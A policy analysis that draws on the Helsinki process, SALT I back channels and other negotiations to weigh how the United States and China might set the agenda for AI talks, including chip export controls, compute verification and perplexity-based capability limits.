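The Soviet Union wanted the conference to confirm Europe's post-war frontiers, while Western governments wanted people and information to move more freely between East and West. A 1975 American briefing paper from the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, *Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE)*, credits the United States, its allies and the neutral states with getting freer movement onto the agenda.

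Delegates preparing the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) spent more than six months on the agenda alone. Their *Final Recommendation of the Helsinki Consultations* (1973) grouped most subjects into three "baskets". The first covered security, including frontiers and general principles such as respect for human rights. The second covered economics, science and the environment, and the third covered human contacts, information, culture and education. A fourth item dealt with what would happen after the conference. The governments would adopt the final documents at the closing stage, and any one of them could block a decision by objecting, so Moscow couldn't accept the text on frontiers and drop the one on human contacts.

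According to Hakkarainen's *A State of Peace in Europe*, delegates had to address everything on the agenda set by these recommendations and could address nothing else. The main negotiations took almost two more years and 2,341 official meetings.

Western governments also used the closing summit to keep the baskets together. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted the talks to end with one, and they would not agree to it until they had seen satisfactory results. In April 1975 a British minister, Roy Hattersley, told parliament that there had to be progress on all the baskets (Hansard, 1975).

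The dispute over frontiers was really about Germany. Moscow wanted the existing borders accepted as permanent, while West Germany wanted to keep open a peaceful reunification with the East. In the Final Act, the 35 states called their frontiers "inviolable" and promised not to attack them. A sentence under a separate principle allowed frontiers to change peacefully and by agreement. West German diplomats fought over that sentence down to a comma. Both sides could accept the text, and Germany reunified peacefully in 1990.

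The Helsinki package, however, left out two disputes that were handled elsewhere. NATO had refused to attend the conference until there was progress on Berlin, the most dangerous dispute in Europe, and the four powers responsible for the city reached an agreement that took effect in June 1972. Governments sent troop cuts to separate talks in Vienna, which stalled over starting troop figures and closed in 1989 without a treaty. The conference was easier because it did not have to handle either problem.

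The Final Act was not legally binding, and governments could not force each other to carry it out. At the first review meeting, in Belgrade, East and West deadlocked over human rights, according to a February 1978 news report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. But they met again in Madrid and Vienna. In her foreword to Ghebali's *The Diplomacy of Détente* (2021), the historian Hélène Carrère d'Encausse judges that the process did best on military matters. Economic results were disappointing. In 1977 the Soviet Union adopted a constitution that put Soviet law above any international definition of human rights. The baskets kept human rights in the text, but Soviet dissidents got much less from it than they had hoped.

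### Dates, freezes and domestic support

The table compares the five agendas on the features that seem most likely to explain their different results.

| Agenda | Date for the main dispute | Limits on unilateral moves | Support at home | Did progress on one subject depend on the others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | Start by May 1996, finish by May 1999 | No change of "status", but no settlement freeze | Very narrow in Israel; Hamas rejected the agreement | No, interim steps took effect first |
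| Iran | None | None on missiles or regional conduct | Weak in the US Congress | No |
| China and Taiwan | None | None | Fairly steady for ECFA, divided over services | No |
| India and Pakistan | Discussed from the start, no deadline | A ceasefire from November 2003 | Some Pakistani parties opposed the bus service across Kashmir, arguing that it would dilute the main dispute | Not formally, but one attack stopped all the talks |
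| Helsinki | Settled in the final text, with a review meeting in 1977 | A promise not to use force against frontiers | Little public interest in the West | Yes, all 35 states had to accept the final result |

The Oslo agreement failed even though it set a date for the two sides to start talking about the central dispute. Neither side would lose anything specific if the talks led nowhere. The date may even have made things worse, because each side knew how long it had to improve its position. A deadline is more useful if something both sides value expires with it.

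A freeze addresses this problem more directly, but the side that is changing the situation has to give something up, so it will usually want something in return. The closest thing to a freeze in these cases was the Kashmir ceasefire, which suited both armies and which Padder described as still in effect in 2012. The US-China AI talks have neither a date for discussing chips nor a freeze on new controls, and Washington tightened its restrictions three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen.

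Domestic support matters more the longer an issue waits, because a long delay leaves time for elections. New governments in Israel and the United States disliked the agreements they inherited. But a policy can survive a change of leaders. By the time of the Helsinki signing, France, West Germany, Britain and the United States had all changed leaders since the main negotiations began. Western policy survived because the allies had worked it out together and mid-level officials kept negotiating throughout.

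Western governments at Helsinki protected the issue Moscow liked least by making agreement on each subject depend on agreement on the others. As a result, nobody gained anything for two years, and the method worked only because Moscow badly wanted the text on frontiers. Israel and the PLO could hardly have delayed their agreement until they settled Jerusalem, since both needed one soon. They might have done better to tie the later stages of self-government to a settlement freeze and to action against attacks, so that each side had something to lose while Jerusalem remained unsettled.

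## What can back channels do for an agenda?

Israel and the PLO could agree on an agenda at Oslo partly because almost nobody knew they were meeting. In the official talks in Washington, Israel refused to sit down with the PLO, so other Palestinians attended as part of Jordan's delegation. The secret talks produced an agreement in less than a year, while the official ones produced none in two years.

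*Back-Channel Negotiation* (Wanis-St. John, 2006) defines a back channel as an official negotiation held in secret, either alongside the open talks or instead of them. The negotiators are usually closer to the leaders than ordinary diplomats are, and have looser instructions. Track II meetings can be just as private, but the experts and former officials who attend have no authority to commit their governments. A private contact can become a back channel if a leader authorises it. In 1985 South Africa's justice minister began meeting the imprisoned Nelson Mandela and told President Botha only later, and Botha then approved the contacts.

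### Asking in private

Suppose Washington wonders whether Beijing would accept a rule on testing AI models in return for looser chip controls. Asking openly would concede that the controls are negotiable, and if Beijing refused, the administration would have to explain to Congress why it made the offer. So Washington may never ask, and neither government would learn whether the trade is possible.

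A back channel lets the two governments find out in stages whether an issue can go on the agenda. An envoy first asks whether the other side would discuss it. If so, the envoys look for wording that both governments could defend at home, then ask what each would want in return. The leaders put the item on a public agenda only if they like the answers. Until then, either side can stop and deny that anyone made an offer.

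Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington would gain 3 from the trade, as in the earlier bargaining example, but would lose 4 if Beijing refused it publicly. Washington should then ask only if it thinks the chance of a yes is above 57%. If Washington would lose only 0.5 from a private refusal, it should ask if the chance is above 14%. But if half of all refused offers leaked, the chance would have to be above 43%.

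Leaders can also float different proposals in open and secret talks and compare the reactions. The Palestinian negotiator Saeb Erekat thought Israel abused this. He told Wanis-St. John that when the Israelis disliked his answers in the open talks, they took the matter to one of his colleagues in secret.

### Kissinger, Dobrynin and the submarines

In December 1970 the Soviet Union formally proposed a treaty on missile defences alone. On 9 January 1971 Henry Kissinger met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, at the Soviet embassy in Washington. According to the University of Virginia Press, Kissinger said the United States would accept such a treaty if neither side started building new land-based intercontinental missiles while they negotiated over offensive weapons.

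Moscow could ask questions before accepting or refusing. According to a U.S. State Department record, Dobrynin came back to ask whether the freeze would cover only the number of missiles or also their quality, and which defences the treaty would allow. Kissinger said the freeze would cover only the number, because nobody could verify a freeze on quality. In February Dobrynin confirmed that the Soviet leadership accepted the link in principle.

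In May Kissinger wanted the leaders' letters to say that the governments would conclude both agreements "simultaneously". He also wanted to strengthen the sentence on the missile freeze by replacing "discussed" with "worked on". According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on these talks, Dobrynin replied that asking Moscow again would take another two weeks. He suggested that Kissinger put the point in an oral note instead, and Kissinger gave way. When the official talks resumed, the Soviet delegation wanted to finish the treaty on defences before it discussed the freeze.

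They handled submarine missiles worse. Kissinger had mentioned limits on submarines in January, but when Dobrynin asked what he meant, Kissinger said he had no specific proposal, another U.S. State Department record shows. By May they had agreed to freeze land-based missiles without settling whether to include those on submarines. Nixon and Kissinger had kept the channel secret from the secretaries of state and defence and from Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, so the officials most likely to notice the gap did not know there was a text to check.

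Meanwhile Smith was negotiating in Vienna with his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov. At a dinner on 4 May, Semenov suggested linking missile defences to restraint on land-based missiles. That Sunday he talked to Smith about it for five hours on a boat. Smith reported the idea as a new Soviet proposal, although it closely resembled what Kissinger had offered in secret.

Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin on 11 May to complain. Smith now wanted to give Semenov a formal answer, and Kissinger could not stop him without revealing the channel. Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to make proposals and "can talk on anything he likes".

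Smith learned the truth over breakfast with Kissinger on 19 May, the day before the public announcement. According to Smith's note of the meeting, published by the U.S. State Department, he told Kissinger that the drafting was imprecise and that people would criticise the two countries for having "agreed to agree". Kissinger said he could make no further changes. Smith wrote in his memoirs that he had also told Kissinger the freeze did not seem to cover submarine missiles.

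The two governments spent the next year on the submarine question. Smith (1972) reminded Kissinger in a private message that the Soviet delegation had said it would be inappropriate to include submarine missiles at that stage. In January 1972 Dobrynin, who said he was thinking out loud, suggested that they could leave submarines unlimited, cap the number of submarines, or cap the total number of missiles on land and at sea. Kissinger (1972) passed this on to Smith in *Backchannel Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, but he reversed Moscow's preference, writing that the Soviets would rather limit missiles than submarines, and had to send a correction.

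According to the State Department, Dobrynin said in February that a new American submarine programme had made a deal very difficult. A freeze would stop Soviet construction while the United States prepared to build. On 21 May, days before the signing, Kissinger was still arguing over whether the Soviet total should start from 48 modern submarines or from about 41 to 43.

Kissinger told Smith that only a highly secretive process could have achieved the link between defensive and offensive weapons. This is hard to judge, because Semenov was offering much the same thing in Vienna by early May, though Kissinger's offer may already have changed minds in Moscow by then. Smith thought the Soviets had favoured the link from the start and had only partly abandoned it in late 1970. There is clearer evidence that the secrecy caused confusion. The State Department volume on the talks describes the exchanges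 between Smith and Kissinger as often "a dialogue of miscommunication". Kissinger could probably have kept the benefits of secrecy and avoided much of the trouble by letting one or two weapons specialists read the text before he agreed to it.

### Oman, 2012 to 2013

The United States and Iran had no diplomatic relations, so even agreeing to talk was a political risk. Sultan Qaboos of Oman offered to host the talks. Jake Sullivan, then an American foreign policy official, made a first secret trip in 2012, according to the Obama Presidency Oral History. He returned in March 2013 with William Burns, the deputy secretary of state. In *The Death of a Temperate Leader in an Intemperate Region*, Burns (2020) calls the talks the first sustained diplomatic contact between the two countries in 35 years.

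In March, the Americans simply wanted to see whether the United States and Iran could arrange bilateral talks, officials said in MPR News' *How the Iran deal happened* (2013). They also raised Iran's role in Syria, its threats to close the Strait of Hormuz, and the cases of Americans missing or detained in Iran. They left believing that the Iranian envoys had at least some authority from the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to The New Daily's *How it happened* (2013). Without that authority, Washington would have learned little from the envoys' answers about what Iran would accept.

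Al-Monitor (2015) reports that Hassan Rouhani, who won Iran's presidential election that June, apparently learned of the channel only after the vote, from the outgoing foreign minister, Ali Akbar Salehi. The talks continued under him, probably because Khamenei remained in charge and Rouhani also wanted a nuclear deal.

After Rouhani took office in August, the two sides held four more meetings with a narrower purpose, which The National describes as advancing the stalled nuclear talks with the world powers. These meetings produced much of the interim agreement that Iran and six powers reached in Geneva in November, according to EA WorldView's summary of an Associated Press report. In this case the envoys had expert help. Robert Einhorn, an American arms control adviser, joined the March meeting straight from the official nuclear talks, according to Al-Monitor. ABC News (2013) reported that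 technical experts took part in the discussions.

But Washington did not tell its allies, including Israel, until September. An ally that learns about a deal late has little chance to improve it and more reason to oppose it. Earlier consultation might not have won Israel over, though, and a leak could have ended the talks. The secret talks also did not build support in Congress, which the full nuclear agreement later lacked.

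### Drafts without a government to sign them

*The Back Channel* (Coll, 2009) revealed that from 2004 to 2007, the leaders of India and Pakistan had special envoys negotiate secretly over Kashmir in hotel rooms in Bangkok, Dubai and London, alongside their official dialogue. The envoys sought a settlement that did not depend on moving the border. Under this settlement, according to the Atlantic Council, Kashmir would become an autonomous region whose residents could travel and trade freely across the dividing line, and both armies would gradually withdraw as violence declined.

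By early 2007, Indian and Pakistani negotiators had "come to semicolons", according to Coll's article, as quoted in Dawn's *Musharraf’s falling popularity spoilt Kashmir breakthrough* (2009). The governments would have signed a finished deal at a public ceremony, according to the Institute for the Study of Diplomacy's *The Kashmir Back Channel*. But Pakistan's military president, Pervez Musharraf, was losing his hold on power. Coll concluded that the effort failed for this reason and not because of a dispute over the terms, according to Kumar's *India, Pakistan held secret high-level talks* (2009).

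Musharraf had reviewed the talks with his senior generals and two Foreign Ministry officials, which gave him some support in the army but very little outside it. A later Pakistani foreign minister said there was no record of Musharraf's proposals, according to Pakistan Link's *Talking with India*. The envoys had been able to discuss a compromise because the talks were deniable, but this also made it easy for the next government to disown it.

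Israelis and Palestinians lost a draft agreement in a similar way. From September 1994 to October 1995, a group led by the Israeli minister Yossi Beilin and the PLO official Mahmoud Abbas secretly wrote a framework on Jerusalem, refugees and the other issues that the Oslo Accords had postponed. After Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin was assassinated in November 1995, neither side thought it could publish the draft. Beilin says he had told the foreign minister, Shimon Peres, about the work, but not Rabin.

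Pruitt (2008) warns that heavy reliance on back channels can produce "flimsy agreements" that have too narrow a base or don't deal with major issues. He recommends taking the time to assemble a broad coalition. Wanis-St. John suggests using secrecy early and reducing it as the talks go on. People left out of a secret negotiation can still obstruct the result. The Israeli army had no part in the first Oslo talks, and a Palestinian negotiator thought this exclusion led it to take a harder line in the next round.

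An American president who explored a chip deal in secret would face the same problem. The Commerce Department would have to write the new rules, and Congress could pass a law against them.

### How Soviet physicists came to oppose missile defences

The Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. The scientists had no power to negotiate, but they could discuss weapons in technical detail. At a 1962 meeting, for example, American and Soviet scientists proposed monitoring nuclear tests with sealed boxes of seismic instruments, which might have reduced the need for inspectors.

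At the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, the Soviet physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov argued for missile defences, according to British Pugwash (2025). American scientists argued against them that year, saying that a determined attacker could defeat them and that building them would lead both sides to build more missiles. According to an article in Physics Today, Millionshchikov and another senior physicist, Lev Artsimovich, later helped persuade their government of the American view, and so contributed to the 1972 treaty limiting such defences.

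How much these back channels contributed is disputed. *Communicators in the Cold War* credits Pugwash, and a smaller US-Soviet group led by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, with a major contribution. Kraft (2018) is more cautious, and thinks Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may also have influenced policy directly.

There is good evidence that the Soviet scientists changed their minds. According to another Physics Today article, a group from the Soviet Academy of Sciences later wrote to American colleagues recalling how American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists. The evidence that the scientists changed their government's policy is weaker, because much of it comes from participants. In a 1972 statement cited in Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb*, Millionshchikov himself credited Pugwash with examining proposals that went into at least five treaties.

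The physicists may have persuaded Soviet leaders that defences were not worth keeping, but the leaders also had a simpler motive for putting defences first on the agenda. A treaty on defences alone would have let them continue building missiles.

### Unofficial US-China meetings on AI

American and Chinese experts have several places to discuss AI without committing their governments.

| Dialogue | Participants | Recent meeting | Subjects |
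|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings and Tsinghua University | Experts on security and technology | Thirteenth round, Dubai, November 2025; 14 rounds by June 2026 | AI and national security, levels of risk, loss of control |
| Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy | Former officials, academics and industry experts | Eighth meeting, Beijing, October 2025 | Semiconductors, AI, mobile networks, more contact between governments |
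| China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue | Chinese officials and think tanks, the Asia Society and other Americans | Third meeting, Beijing, August 2026 | Political trust, trade, AI and other technologies |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | AI scientists from China, North America and Europe | Shanghai, July 2025 | Human control of advanced AI, safety checks before release |

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has met since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) reports that two foundations paid for the early rounds, which took place in neutral countries. In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), the American participant R. David Edelman says such meetings let participants explore policy ideas while leaving governments "total deniability". He and his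 colleague Ryan Hass name attacks on critical infrastructure and biological terrorism as the AI risks that worry both countries.

Hass also calls the official talks of 2024 "shambolic" because the two delegations arrived with different expectations about the agenda. The Brookings-Tsinghua group had been meeting for more than four years by then, and its members may have understood each other well, but that did not ensure that the officials would.

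The digital economy dialogue run by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund shows that chips and AI can fit on the same unofficial agenda. The National Committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists both among the subjects and reports that participants developed joint recommendations. Less than a year later, the American government still kept chips out of the official talks. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that the Track 1.5 meetings, which include officials as well as outside experts, also cover AI.

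The scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety publish more specific statements. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed "red lines" for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. In Shanghai they asked developers to show their national authorities that advanced models were safe before releasing them.

Neither government has publicly credited any of these meetings with an item on its agenda. The most likely case of influence is the Chinese proposal for shared categories of AI risk, which resembles the framework the experts discussed in Dubai. The incident channel is another candidate, since Xiao Qian, who spoke alongside Edelman in Geneva, had suggested something like it in May. But rival powers have used hotlines for decades, and officials could easily have thought of this themselves. Similarly, the Chinese scholar Zhao Hai called in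 January for official AI talks to resume, according to the newsletter aisafetychina, but many others wanted the same thing.

Influence can also run from the government to the experts. When Craig Mundie sounded out Chinese counterparts in early September, Washington had already drafted the proposals. The administration has not said that it asked him to do this. If it did, he was acting more like a back-channel envoy than a Track II participant.

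## Should limits on computing power be on the early agenda?

Jamieson Greer ruled export controls out of the September 2026 talks, but he did not mention other measures on computing power, such as the two countries warning each other about very large training runs. Computing power covers at least five items, and negotiators could decide separately where each belongs on the agenda.

| Item | Who wants it | Who would resist | What it would reveal |
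|---|---|---|---|
| Easing chip export controls | Beijing and American chipmakers | Congress and much of the US administration | How badly Chinese developers need foreign chips |
| Rented access to chips abroad | Chinese AI companies and the data centres that serve them | The US Treasury, the National Security Council and Congress | Which companies rent, where and how much |
| Notice of very large training runs | Neither government listed it for November | Probably developers in both countries | When a rival expects to have a stronger model |
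| Chip location and counting | Congress, for American chips abroad | Probably Beijing | Where the data centres are, including any military ones |
| Agreed caps on training | A few analysts, in looser terms | Both governments, at present | How close each country is to the cap |

Easing export controls or the limits on renting computing power would be a US concession to China. Rules on notice, counting and caps could bind both countries, though the same rule might burden one much more than the other.

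### What Washington sells and what Beijing lets in

Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced AI chip that Washington licenses for sale to China, one generation behind the company's Blackwell chips. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive, an outside laboratory must test the chips in the United States, and chips entering the country on their way to China incur a 25% tariff.

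Scott Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity" of H200 orders because China was developing competing chips, according to Mint. But Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the three months to 25 October. It then stopped shipping them without explaining why. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

That permission has to come from Beijing. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, and that each company must keep most of the chips it is allowed to buy outside the mainland. Chinese companies apparently want more American chips than their government will let in.

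One alternative is to rent computing power from a data centre in another country. Washington restricted this with its rule of 16 November, just before the Shenzhen summit. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies a significant amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. That is about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

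The rule treats data centres that share a workload as one, so a company cannot escape it by spreading a job over several sites. It also applies to chips that are already installed. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show someone.

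The bureau used to advise that selling computing power was a service outside its rules, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The rule may therefore be open to challenge in court.

Congress may soon remove that doubt. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which still has to pass but has done so each year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The Match Act would tighten the limits on chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act would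 require advanced chips sent abroad to be trackable.

### Why keep the controls out?

In July, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argued in an article for Brookings that the AI dialogue should be an exchange between technical experts rather than a negotiation. The experts would explain how their governments test models for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, and each side would adopt what it found useful. Their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which neither president's commitment to human control depended on the other's. Neither side has to compensate the other in such an exchange, so there is no need to bring chips into the talks. If the governments want to discuss export controls, MacCarthy and Schonander would have them do so separately.

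Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom the article quotes, also wants to leave export controls out of the dialogue. He would tighten them to keep the largest possible lead over China, and he argues that this would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, takes nearly the opposite view of the controls, calling them "a policy of the past" that helps Beijing push its companies towards Chinese chips. People with opposing views of the controls can therefore agree to keep them out of the AI talks.

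McGuire's version is harder to achieve because he also wants agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. In the bargaining example with four issues, China lost 5 by accepting a testing rule and could recover that only through chips. Beijing might accept constraints on American AI instead, but modest ones may not be enough, especially while Washington is tightening chip controls. MacCarthy and Schonander avoid this problem by asking for much less.

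Some practical evidence also supports keeping limits on computing power off the early agenda. American hacking charges ended the cyber working group in 2014, but the November 2026 chip rule did not stop the Shenzhen summit. Washington had made no promise about chips in the AI dialogue that the rule could break. The summit might have gone ahead anyway, though, and the dialogue itself may have suffered. MacCarthy expected the dialogue to survive the dispute over Nvidia, but there is still no public sign that the late-November round took place.

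In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Guo Shan of Hutong Research said the chance of AI safety talks had probably shrunk since the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Beijing could see an internal fight in Washington and did not really know whom to talk to. If she is right, the dispute over chips affected the talks even though chips were left off the agenda.

### Why put them in?

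Chinese officials link chips to the rest of the relationship whether or not chips are on the agenda. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the November rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The Commerce Ministry made the same complaint in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, and threatened countermeasures "if the US persists". The published AI texts do not mention chips, so these officials must have had some broader understanding in mind. Beijing can therefore accuse Washington of bad faith over an issue that the two sides never put on the agenda.

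In May, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, called chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. The Fudan scholars objected to the terms of the H200 sales as well as to the limits. They thought that paying the US government a share of the revenue would mean accepting "continued U.S. extraction of value", and that testing in the United States raised fears of tampering and hidden access. They wrote that China was unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access.

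But the same article predicted phased technical consultations on specific issues, not a single, comprehensive relaxation. Neither Xi nor Zhu Feng of Nanjing University was asking for chips to come first. Xi was milder in Shenzhen than his ministries, saying that differences the two sides could not resolve for now "should be managed in a constructive way". In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Zhu said the summit would "not alter the fundamental choices the US has made" about competing with China.

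The two governments have also bargained over export controls in their trade talks, though American officials can still say that chip controls are not up for negotiation in the AI dialogue. In September 2025 Washington extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and the next month Beijing answered with broad controls on rare earths, the metals that many electronic and military products need. Both governments shelved these measures under the trade truce.

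The controls have moved quickly since Greer's statement. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reported in October, as the AI talks were making progress, that China had proposed its own restrictions on technology exports, including AI. The American rule followed in November, and congressional leaders cleared the three bills in early December. The controls are excluded from the talks and are changing while officials discuss easier items, as multiple warheads did during SALT I.

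The bills would also make a later trade harder, because a president can change a licensing policy fairly easily but cannot promise to sell a chip that Congress has banned. China has seen Congress constrain a president before, with the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The Democrats won both chambers in November, but that may not help Beijing much, since Democrats such as Senator Elizabeth Warren back all three bills.

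### What could Washington offer?

The bargaining example traded chips for testing and assumed that easier access to chips was worth 8 to China. H200 sales are probably worth much less, since otherwise Beijing would have let the chips in Hong Kong through. If the sales are worth less than 5 to China, they would not be enough for it to accept the testing rule, even if no one in Washington objected.

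Beijing may care more about stopping new controls than about removing old ones. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told NDTV that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". Halting new controls would also be a smaller concession for Washington than relaxing existing ones. Suppose a one-year halt left China 4 points better off and the United States 2 points worse off. Suppose also, as in the earlier small trade, that a rule on testing for a few dangerous abilities left China 1 point worse off and the United States 3 points better off. Together, the two measures would leave China 3 points better off and the United States 1 point better off, and Washington could keep every control it already has.

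The United States could also offer rented access to computing power in return. The bureau reviews these licences case by case, so the administration can be more or less generous without changing the rule, at least until Congress writes its own. A rental is also easier to reverse than a sale, because an operator in Malaysia can cut off a tenant if Beijing breaks its side of the deal, while a chip that has reached China stays there. This makes rented access suitable for a small first exchange between governments that do not trust each other.

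Beijing might dislike it for the same reason. MacCarthy writes that Chinese authorities do not want American chips in their AI systems because Washington could exploit the dependence at any time, and that they would accept weaker chips for a while to avoid it. Renting computing power would leave China even more exposed than owning the chips. Beijing might still value access as a temporary supply, but less so as Chinese factories caught up.

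President Trump told Fox News that the United States could allow the sale of Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. That timeline is compatible with the 18-month minimum in the AI Overwatch Act, so the governments could at least agree on when to review the question. But a date for selling old chips would be a small concession, and, as Oslo showed, a date achieves little if neither side loses anything by missing it.

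### What could inspectors count?

To check compliance with a compute agreement, a government has to know how many chips the other country has, where they are and what they are being used for.

American chips are the easiest to count. Exporters that use the new rule's exemption for US-owned customers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil must report each month the type, number, computing power and final destination of the chips they ship. But Chinese chips made up more than 41% of AI chip shipments within China in 2025, according to Fudan University. A count based on American records would miss all of these, along with any smuggled chips, so a full count needs Beijing's cooperation. As Chinese production grows, that count will become harder to reconstruct the longer it is delayed.

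Software can help establish where a chip is. One method is to send the chip a signal and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But Nvidia later said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can show US auditors where its processors are, Eastland reports. The Fudan scholars' worry about hidden access suggests that China would object to American tracking software in its own data centres. A mutual agreement would need equipment that both sides could inspect.

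Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. The same hardware can train a new model or answer users' questions with an existing one, and the two look alike from outside the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) identified six ways for states to check rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through protection for whistleblowers. Because these methods are largely independent, a government would have to defeat several at once to cheat undetected. But many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been rigorously tested, so the paper supports starting the engineering work more than it supports signing a cap.

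A country could hide a run of 10²⁴ operations much more easily than one of 10²⁷. A data centre at the new rule's threshold can perform about 750,000 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. If it achieves 40% of that, a reasonable assumption for a large run, it performs about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. A run of 10²⁴ operations would fit in one unremarkable building. A run of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days would take about 430 times as much hardware as the threshold data centre, or roughly 140,000 of the advanced chips. The chips alone would draw well over 100 megawatts, which requires buildings, cooling equipment and power lines that are visible in satellite images.

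An agreement that covers only enormous runs is therefore much easier to check than one that also covers ordinary data centres. But a fixed cap becomes looser as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given result halved every year, a developer that stayed under a cap of 10²⁷ operations could in three years produce a model that would take 8 × 10²⁷ today. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap towards the range where cheating is easy.

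Caps would also be hard to make fair. A cap set just above the largest American training run would restrain nobody at first, and one set lower would stop American developers while Chinese ones were still approaching it. Capping each country's total chips at current levels would preserve the American lead, as Moscow thought in 1973 that a freeze on multiple warheads would. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA, so an American negotiator would have trouble proposing any cap.

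### Measuring the model instead of the chips

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

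Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. The tester shows the model a passage one token (a word or word fragment) at a time and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token before seeing it. For a passage of *N* tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*). If the model gave every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, as if it had been guessing among eight equally likely choices.

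Perplexity measures something the finished model can do, rather than the computing power that went into it. Using it solves the problem of the ageing cap, because a developer that found a more efficient method would still have to report the better score. Beijing might also find it attractive because it does not require counting chips. But an inspector needs the model itself to measure perplexity, and a dishonest developer could hand over a weaker one. Perplexity also cannot be measured until some of the training has taken place, whereas a data centre is visible during construction.

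Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit based on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. That training can make a model much better at tasks such as breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could then build the kind of model the limit was meant to catch while staying under it.

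Kaplan's objection is more serious between rival governments than between laboratories, because governments have stronger reasons to exploit the gap and fewer ways to see inside each other's companies. Compute has a related weakness, but a compute count would at least include reinforcement learning, which uses chips. Perplexity could be a useful second measurement for models that developers are willing to show, but it cannot replace knowing where the hardware is.

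### Notice before limits

Notice of very large training runs seems the most suitable of the five items for the first meetings. Each government would tell the other when a company in its country began a run above some high threshold, without describing the data or the method. Neither government would have to stop anything or change its export rules, and officials could send the notices through the incident channel.

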